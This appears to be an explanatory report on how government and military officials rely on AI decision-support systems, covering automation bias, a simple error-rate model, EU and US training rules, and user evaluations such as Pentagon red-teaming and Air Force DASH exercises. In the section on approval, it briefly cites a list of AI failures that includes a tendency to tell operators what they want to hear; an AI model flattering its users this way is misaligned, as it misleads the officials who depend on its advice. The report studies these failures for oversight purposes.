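# Officials' understanding of AI failure modes and its effect on operational errors

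## How AI errors reach official decisions, and why rules call for training

A failure mode of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a recurring way in which it goes wrong. A language model may cite a report that does not exist, or a benefits system may keep using last year's income figures. Officials mostly encounter such failures through decision-support systems, which give information or recommendations to the person making a decision. Caseworkers consult them when assessing claims. Military uses include identifying enemy forces, collecting intelligence and prioritising medical care (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*).

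An official who acts on wrong AI output may make an operational error, meaning a wrong decision or action in real use. It is an open question whether officials make fewer of these errors once they know how their system fails, and whether they should learn this by helping to evaluate it. Few studies measure operational errors. Most measure earlier outcomes: what people know about a system, how much they trust it, how often they check it, or how many wrong answers they give in a test. A person can improve on all of these without making better decisions at work.

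In the spring of 2026, the US military made plans to act against a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that staff had produced with AI, according to unnamed sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

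### From the system's error to the official's

An AI error becomes an official's error only if the person who receives the wrong output and everyone who handles the matter later miss the mistake. Suppose a housing office uses software to compare applicants' documents with payroll records. The software attaches the earnings of another person with the same name and recommends refusal. The caseworker sees nothing odd in the summary, which gives an income figure and a payroll reference, and doesn't open the payroll record. The supervisor doesn't open it either, and signs after confirming that the figure is above the legal limit.

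Wrong outputs are hard to foresee because AI systems do not fail where a person would. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". The systems did well on some expert-level questions but failed at simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. An official who sees a system do a difficult task therefore learns little about whether it will do an easy one correctly.

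The mistakes are also hard to spot. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output, where an older machine might have stopped working. Checking that output also takes effort. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in all. They cite earlier work in which people placed more undue trust in a system when its output was harder to verify, and in which mental overload was the main obstacle to verifying it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

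Later checks help only if they are independent. If two reviewers each miss half of the errors, and each goes back to the original records, about a quarter of the errors get past both. If the second reviewer reads only the summary that the first one approved, close to half may still get through. Speed also leaves less time for checking. During the war with Iran, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI tool for finding targets, reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that had previously taken hours or days to arrive.

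### The terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a road that closed last month. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no alert, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it.

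Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Researchers disagree about whether it is distinct from automation bias, and Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful when a study records checking and decisions separately, because a person can check carefully and still accept the wrong answer.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting algorithmic advice that is right or better than one's own judgement. For example, a commuter might ignore an app's correct detour because it once sent her the wrong way, and then sit in traffic for an hour. Calibrated reliance lies between the two faults and means accepting advice where the system is likely to be right, and checking or rejecting it where it is not.

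Several kinds of teaching aim at calibrated reliance. AI literacy training is general instruction in what AI systems can and cannot do and how to check their output. Failure exposure is narrower and shows trainees real or staged failures of the system they will use. In a user evaluation, the people who will rely on a system help test it. They may learn its failure modes in the process, although the main purpose is usually to judge the system.

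### Counting both kinds of error

Training that makes people more suspicious of a system can prevent some errors and cause others. A simple model shows how the two add up. Suppose an official decides a long run of similar cases with advice from one system. Let e be the share of the advice that is wrong, a the share of wrong advice that the official accepts, and r the share of right advice that the official wrongly overrides. Then:

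total error rate = e·a + (1 − e)·r

The first term covers commission errors, and omission errors too if the system's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. The second term covers cases where the official rejected good advice. The model assumes that an official who rejects wrong advice then decides correctly.

The table shows an illustrative calculation for 1,000 cases. The 74% is a commission-error rate from a simulator experiment, and the other figures are hypothetical.

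| Per 1,000 cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (e = 5%) | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 37 (a = 74%) | 20 (a = 40%) |
| Right advice overridden | 9.5 (r = 1%) | 38 (r = 4%) |
| Total errors | 46.5 | 58 |

The training nearly halves the acceptance of wrong advice, but total errors rise by about a quarter. The official receives 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so even a slight increase in suspicion makes the official reject many right ones. The training would look clearly successful in a test that presented only wrong advice, because those added errors could not occur. An official who followed the system every time would make 50 errors, slightly more than the untrained official and fewer than the trained one.

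When does training help? Write a₀ and r₀ for the rates before training, and a₁ and r₁ for the rates after it. Training lowers the total if

e·a₁ + (1 − e)·r₁ < e·a₀ + (1 − e)·r₀

which rearranges to

e·(a₀ − a₁) > (1 − e)·(r₁ − r₀)

The left side is the wrong advice people newly catch, and the right side is the right advice they newly reject. If r does not rise, any fall in a is a gain. If r does rise, training reduces total errors only if the fall in a divided by the rise in r exceeds (1 − e)/e, which is 19 when e is 5%. In the example, a falls by 34 percentage points and r rises by 3, a ratio of about 11, so the training increases total errors. If r had risen only to about 2.8%, the total would have stayed the same.

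The threshold depends heavily on how accurate the system is. With the same changes in a and r, training reduces total errors once the system is wrong in more than about 8% of cases. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a must fall by more than 99 times as much as r rises. Even an official who learned to catch every piece of wrong advice, so that a fell from 74% to zero, would then make more errors overall if r rose by one percentage point. General warnings about AI are therefore most likely to increase errors with the most accurate systems. People are also most inclined to over-trust those systems, if Lyell and Coiera are right.

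Knowledge of a particular failure mode can work differently, because it tells people where to look. In the housing office example, the untrained official made 46.5 errors. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 cases involve applicants who share a name with someone else, and that half of the 50 wrong recommendations are in those cases. An official who knows about the name problem opens the payroll record in those 40 cases, finds the right answer each time, and treats all other cases as before. Accepted errors fall from 37 to 18.5, r does not rise, and the total falls to 28. This official still accepts 37% of wrong advice, but makes fewer than half as many errors as the official in the table who accepts 40%. These numbers are also hypothetical, but they show why it matters whether training teaches people to distinguish between cases or only to distrust the system.

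The model leaves out two things that can change the answer. One is that people who reject wrong advice may still decide the case wrongly. If a share w of them do, the benefit of catching wrong advice shrinks by that share, and the condition becomes e·(1 − w)·(a₀ − a₁) > (1 − e)·(r₁ − r₀). Training then has to help officials catch more wrong advice to meet the condition, especially in hard cases where they have little else to go on.

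Some errors also do more harm than others, which can favour training. In the example, training prevents 17 acceptances of wrong advice and causes 28.5 needless overrides, so it is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does at least 1.7 times as much harm as overriding right advice. That may well be true where the advice is to board a foreign ship and an override only means another look at the evidence. But overriding right advice can also do serious harm. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected that output.

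### What the rules require

Several governments already require or recommend training for people who use AI, without waiting for measurements of a and r. They assume that people who understand a system's limits will make better decisions with it.

The broadest military text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that the United States developed and states unveiled in The Hague in February 2023. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By October 2024 the number was close to 60. Under Provision G, which Kahn and colleagues quote in full, states should train personnel who use military AI or approve its use so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities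 and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

Provision G is based on the assumptions that training produces understanding and that understanding reduces automation bias. It does not call for states to check afterwards whether either happened. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that the declaration calls for rigorous testing, but that testing is of the systems. A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons came somewhat closer to measurement. Its provisional text of May 2025 includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, and a military could hardly detect the bias without observing how its operators respond to wrong advice.

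The European Union has a binding law on AI literacy, which it recently relaxed. The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use them, such as a ministry that runs a system to assess claims. Article 4 originally required both to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they will use the system. It also states that they do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

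Legislators made the change for reasons of cost. In the regulation's preamble, they wrote that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular, though they still described literacy as a strategic priority. They cited no evidence on whether literacy training had reduced errors, and the revised Article 4 does not require anyone to collect such evidence.

The Act is more specific about high-risk systems, which include many used in asylum, education and criminal proceedings. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the duties in Articles 14 and 26, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. Under Article 14, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies,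 interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent and trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

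Some of the Act's other duties produce useful data. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives the deployer an estimate of e under test conditions. Deployers must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But Articles 4, 14 and 26 do not require anyone to measure a or r. The system's logs alone would not be enough to calculate them, because the calculation also requires the official's final decision and the correct answer to the case.

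Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty on automation bias will be hard to enforce, partly because many official decisions have no agreed correct outcome against which to show that an overseer was biased. They also think the Act misplaces the duty, because it requires providers to enable awareness of a bias that arises inside the deployer's organisation, where providers do not control workload or working practices. Even a caseworker who knows about automation bias can approve a bad recommendation when tired. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will add detail to the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for the result.

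Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, but Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for asylum or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems that are already in service and meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

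In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the AI rules for civilian agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, roughly, AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate such a system to interpret its output and act on it, and the training should fit the particular system and its use. They must also test the system before deployment and monitor its performance and harmful effects afterwards. The memorandum does not require them to count how often operators accept wrong output or override right output, although an agency could choose to do so. It does not cover national security systems.

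The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand how a weapon's autonomous functions work and their limits under realistic conditions. It also requires periodic review of that training and realistic testing of the weapons. Like the civilian memorandum, it does not require ongoing tracking of how often operators wrongly accept or reject a system's output. The training requirement does not cover analysts and commanders who rely on intelligence reports drafted by software, because such software is not a weapon system.

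## Arguments for and against having officials evaluate the AI they use

Most of these rules call for officials to understand a system's limits but don't specify how they should learn them. Officials could learn by evaluating the system themselves, which might mean choosing the test cases, judging the outputs, or working through cases with the system while someone records their decisions. An argument for one of these roles may not support the others.

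### What officials can contribute

Officials know which cases cause trouble and what harm a mistake can do. In the housing office example, 40 of every 1,000 applicants share a name with someone else, and the software gets 25 of those 40 wrong. A tester who picks cases at random needs about 120 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. A caseworker who has sorted out mixed-up payroll records before and knows to pick applicants with shared names needs three for the same chance.

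Software often doesn't struggle with the cases that caseworkers find difficult, although this argument assumes it does. A caseworker may never think to test it on easy tasks, such as adding up three payslips. Officials in an office that auditors punish for overpayments may also underestimate the harm a wrongful refusal does to a family. A fair test would give officials and specialist testers the same number of hours with a system, then count how many of the failures that later occurred in use each group had found.

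A related argument is that laboratory scores don't predict how a system will perform in a particular office. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by an American defence think tank, warns that technical measures of a military AI system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. It recommends that operators work with developers from early on, when design changes are cheapest. One reason laboratory scores can mislead is that the data change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a diagnostic system that misreads information because the hospital's new records software formats it differently. Another reason is that laboratory scores leave out the user, although the person and the system together produce the decisions that matter.

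Specialists could deal with the first problem by running local records through the system themselves. But they can't measure how often officials accept wrong advice or override right advice without watching officials decide. So this argument is strong for testing the system with officials as subjects, and weaker for having officials design or judge the test. An agency could check the argument by ranking several systems by laboratory score and by results with its own staff, then seeing which ranking better matched the errors in the first months of use.

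### Whether testing teaches better than telling

Supporters of user evaluation also expect officials to learn a system's limits better by testing it than by reading about them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of learning. It defined an AI system's "error boundary" as the line between the inputs the system gets right and those it gets wrong. A user's mental model is the user's idea of where that line runs. Where that idea is wrong, the user accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice.

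In one set of experiments, online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with an AI adviser called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the answer, with no gain or loss. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers had generated the correct answers at random, so workers could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

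On average the workers learned, and they scored higher when the error boundary was simple. One worker's AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. She first learned to reject its verdict on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones, but made another mistake on a red one before she understood that colour was irrelevant. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so their results probably overstate how well a typical worker learns.

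The example also supports the opposite view, because someone who already knew about the small circles could have told her about them in one sentence. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test how a system performs on particular groups of cases and then describe the results to users. Testing by a few officials could still find failures that developers miss, but their colleagues might need only a list of those failures. To compare the methods, an agency could randomly assign officials either to test a system or to spend the same amount of time studying other people's findings. Some weeks later, it would give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. Simulator experiments on exposure to failures address part of this question.

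### Generalising from a few cases

Officials who evaluate a system see only a small sample of its behaviour and may draw the wrong lesson from it. The usual worry is that one absurd mistake will put them off a good system.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to an AI tool's mistakes. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

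These reactions look mild, because bids fell by only 6 cents between the first group and the last. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted their skill. They had also seen a summary of the tool's error rate, which could have kept them from overreacting to a striking failure, and an office could easily provide a similar summary.

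Seeing an AI succeed can also mislead people about what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. From 18,972 such judgements they built a model of how people generalise, and used it to predict which questions people would give to various AI models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on those questions, because a short exchange had made people overconfident. The paper gives the example of a system that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve the hardest problems will trust it with all three. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise reports that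 people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

A short, unplanned trial could therefore leave officials too trusting or too suspicious, depending on what they happened to see. A planned test with many cases, a tally of results and some easy tasks would reduce both risks. Researchers could test whether an evaluation improves officials' judgment by asking them before and after it how often the system will fail on several types of case, then comparing their estimates with its record. The critics are right if the estimates become less accurate for types of case the officials didn't test.

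### When an update makes knowledge obsolete

Even an accurate understanding of a system's failures can become outdated when the system is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that she can trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor's decisions about those patients may get worse, even though the new system is more accurate overall.

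The researchers tested the idea in the Marvin game. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, so a Marvin that had failed on blue squares now failed only on small blue squares. For others it also introduced new errors. The first group's scores improved, but the second group did worse than workers whose Marvin had never been updated. They had to learn again which cases Marvin got wrong, and each new error they accepted cancelled out the gains from four correct acceptances.

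To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score as the percentage of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. They trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and retrained them on 5,000. In one test, predicting deaths in hospital, retraining raised a standard measure of accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right, a compatibility score of only 40%.

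Their remedy was to change what the developer minimises in training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. An agency that buys a general-purpose model can't choose λ.

In later work, Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even experts can't explain why a new version of a system gives a different answer to the same input. He considers "update cards" listing changes in a system's accuracy and known limits, but doubts that developers could keep them current for a system that changes every other day, or that general facts would help with a particular case. Users may not notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper on trust in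 updated systems, cites research in which people often kept their trust in a system after such an update.

A good set of test cases remains useful after an update. The housing office can run its shared-name applications through every new version, and caseworkers need to be told only what has changed. Whether telling them is enough depends on how quickly officials adjust. An agency could find out by having some staff rerun the tests while others receive only a notice, and recording how often each group accepts wrong outputs and overrides correct ones before and after the update.

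### Approval, loyalty and blame

A separate argument is that officials who approve a system for others to use should know what they are approving, because they decide where staff may use it and answer for the result. A supplier's summary may leave out the failures that matter most. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, want commanders as well as operators to learn how these systems fail. Their list of failures includes corrupted training data, false sensor readings, and a tendency to tell operators what they want to hear. However, they propose teaching this through training, and officials can know about a failure without having found it themselves. Transport officials, for example, approve aircraft they have never flown. A study could ask approvers who had tested a system, and others who had only read the test report, to write conditions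 for its use, and then compare how many later errors each group's conditions would have prevented.

Evaluating a system may also compromise an official's judgement of it. People who helped to choose a system have a reason to defend it, and a manager who recommended it may explain away later complaints. The risk is greatest where the same people test, select and then supervise the system. An agency can reduce it by having others decide what to buy and by giving testers credit for the faults they find. If loyalty is a serious problem, former evaluators should accept more of the system's wrong advice than colleagues with similar experience who took no part, but they should accept less if evaluation mainly teaches them about the system's faults.

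The objection that evaluating AI could expose officials to more blame is harder to answer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Operators absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even though they may have had little control over what the system did. An official's signature on a test report could make this worse, because after an accident the supplier can point out that the official knew the system's limits.

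Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, made a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the plan.

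Green's criticism applies to evaluations that produce only a signature. But his own proposal needs evidence about how real users respond to wrong advice, which a user evaluation can supply. If the agency can delay the system, restrict it or make the supplier repair it after officials report a fault, responsibility stays with those who have power over the system. Records of past evaluations could show how often reported faults led to such changes, and whom the agency blamed when a known fault later caused harm.

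### Changing the work instead of the worker

A rival view is that agencies should put less effort into teaching people when to trust AI and more into deciding which cases people should see. The best evidence for this view comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026). Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with an AI estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

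In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's estimate for every statement and were right 73.5% of the time, close to the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI. But how they compared with the AI varied greatly between cases. They clearly improved on it when its estimate was 50%, getting 62% right, but would have done better to follow it when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

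The researchers used these results to calculate which statements the AI should decide alone. They then tested several ways of dividing the work, using new participants.

| Division of work | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide with its estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide with a rough signal (three levels) | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
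| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's estimate. Showing them that estimate added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Dividing the work also more than halved the human time.

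Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but under-responded to them because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Training people in how AI fails would not correct this overconfidence, and could increase it by giving them another reason to prefer their own view.

These findings may apply only partly to government. The statements in the study had known answers, which the researchers needed to calibrate the AI, but many official decisions have none. The study also counted all errors equally. At the edge of the automated range, the AI decides cases in which it has a 31% chance of being wrong, and no person reviews them. That risk may be acceptable for trivia but not for refusing someone housing. Where a human must decide every case, the results support showing the AI's estimate, and a three-level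 signal worked just as well.

Redesign still requires testing on users. The researchers could decide which cases to automate and which to leave to people only because they had measured how people performed at each level of AI confidence. An agency would need to take the same measurements of its own officials and repeat them after a major update. It could then compare the redesigned process with one in which trained officials see every case, weighting errors by the harm they cause.

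### Time, and the dispute over military deployment

Evaluating AI takes busy officials' time and delays a system that may be better than the present one. The US military has made this a policy dispute. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered arrangements with suppliers that would let it deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Secretary Pete Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

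The case for speed starts from rivalry with other powers. The strategy describes military AI as a race and treats moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past. Old models also fail, and those failures keep harming people while a new model is being tested. The strategy also has its own version of user evaluation, which is to give operators the AI, collect their feedback within days, and update it quickly.

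Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reply in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that shortening evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators stop trusting a model whose failures nobody has identified and then work around it. They say the Pentagon lacks the staff to test this quickly. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the department relies on suppliers' own benchmarks. In the latest public figures, from 2024, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Despite its push for speed, the department also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

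The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, calls for both speed and assurance. It calls for the most advanced models "without delay", but also for testing and, within 120 days, standard test methods and a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations. The 30-day deployment target comes from the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month mandate to the memorandum, but its public text contains none. They also object that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance.

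A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that deploying a new model at once would avoid g errors a month, and that testing it first takes m months. Let p be the chance that testing finds a serious fault, f the extra errors the fault would cause each month, and k the number of months it would otherwise go unnoticed. Testing first prevents more errors than it causes if

p × f × k > g × m

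If a month of testing allows six avoidable errors, and there is an even chance of finding a fault that would cause four errors a month, testing reduces expected errors only if the fault would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than three months. Supporters of speed expect faults to be found sooner because operators will report problems within days. That is plausible for a tool that crashes, but much less so for one that writes convincing false reports, since operators can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. Rapid updates limit how long any one fault lasts, but each update can introduce new ones. Counting errors also understates the value of testing where a single error could start a fight with another navy.

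A 30-day deadline does not necessarily rule out user evaluation. An official who spends ten minutes on each case can review 300 cases in 50 hours, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 cases. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the same chance requires about 3,000 cases and 500 hours, or roughly three people working full time for the month. Agencies would have to choose the cases and recruit the testers before the model came out, and these estimates hold only if the testers recognise the failure when they see it. Kane and Chaudhry suggest saving time elsewhere by granting provisional security approval quickly, while keeping a separate test of whether the model works and repeating it for each version. They also want experiments that measure how closely operators check AI output at the pace of real operations.

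The department could settle much of this by giving the same new model to similar units, some immediately and others after a month of user evaluation, for work where errors can be corrected. It would then compare both groups' errors from the day the first units received the model, so that errors made during the month of waiting also counted.

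## Evaluations in which officials and other users took part

Officials and other users can help test an AI system at several points, from the first specification to everyday use. The form of testing affects what an organisation learns. In the table, e is again the share of advice that is wrong, a is the share of wrong advice that is accepted, and r is the share of right advice that is overridden.

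| Form of testing | What users do | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Decide which errors are unacceptable, and how rare others must be | Nothing by itself, but it sets the standard |
| Past cases | Work through closed cases with known answers | e, and also a and r if users decide with the system's advice |
| Red-teaming | Try to make the system fail | Which failures exist, but not how common they are |
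| Operational test | Do realistic work with the system under time pressure | e, a and r, if someone scores the users' final decisions |
| Trial beside the old procedure | Some staff use the system and others don't | The difference in total errors |
| Review after launch | Report errors, or check a sample of outputs | e in real use, and a and r if reviewers also check the decisions |

The US military and the British Home Office have run several such evaluations. The announced results are mostly about the software, and none includes participants' error rates after they returned to their normal work.

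### What official procedure requires

The US Air Force has traditionally tested equipment in two stages, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. Operational testing then measures whether "representative personnel" can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. Ordinary users therefore take part mainly in the second stage.

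The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence doesn't work for AI, which developers must keep retraining as conditions change. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The few examples it knew of, such as Project Maven, were capabilities the military had added to larger programmes already in service.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) moves some questions about users into the first stage of testing. It advises government test teams to examine "calibrated trust" and human-machine teamwork while developers can still change the system, and to use the results to plan how units will employ it. The first edition leaves emerging problems with generative AI to later editions.

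### Limits and past cases

Before testing starts, officials can decide which errors would be unacceptable. Caseworkers in the housing office might tolerate a misspelt street name but insist that the software almost never attach another person's earnings to an application. No test can show that an error never happens, so they then need to set a maximum error rate, which determines the size of the test. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the error occurs in no more than one case in 500, the software must process about 1,500 cases without making it.

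Staff can then check the software against these limits using closed applications. They remove the old decision, run the software and compare its output with the right answer, which gives an estimate of e. If caseworkers also decide these applications with the software's advice, the office can calculate a and r before the system affects any applicant. These caseworkers should not have handled the applications before, or they may remember the answers.

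The right answer can be hard to establish. An earlier caseworker may have wrongly refused someone who never appealed, and software that recommends approval would then seem to be wrong. A second team should therefore decide a sample of the cases again from the original records. The office also needs to know whether the developer trained the system on any of these cases, since that can inflate its score.

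### Trying to make the system fail

In autumn 2024 the Pentagon red-teamed language models for military medicine, meaning that people deliberately looked for ways to make the models go wrong. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). They compared three popular models on summarising clinical notes and on giving medical advice as a chatbot. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence crowdsourced the testing, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

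The participants produced more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities, about four each. The Pentagon planned to turn the results into repeatable datasets for evaluating future tools, as Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

The 800 findings don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. People trying to cause failures will find more of them than a clinician would on a normal day, and several people may report the same one.

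The announced results contain no figures on the participants' later errors. The Pentagon could have measured these errors by giving participants and similar colleagues the same note summaries some months later, with faults from the exercise in a few of them.

### Operational tests with battle managers

The Air Force's DASH exercises (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) resemble real work more closely. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, spend about two weeks with software developers. In the first exercise, in April 2025, they worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with prototype AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*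 (2025). Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the run without AI came first.

The second exercise, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools and tried them in 45-minute simulations. Developers often sat beside the battle managers, and some went through the simulation themselves while airmen explained the problem, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

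The tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human teams took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the tools' plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were similar to people's. One correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

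That correction shows how much a test can improve the software. Operators using the original version would have had to catch three bad recommendations in every ten. Correcting the algorithm would remove at least two of those three for every operator, including those who had never heard of the fault.

Operators could not have checked every solution the tools produced. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reading one tool's solutions to a single problem would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. Because the tools ranked their recommendations, the error rate among those near the top matters most, but the Air Force has not given it.

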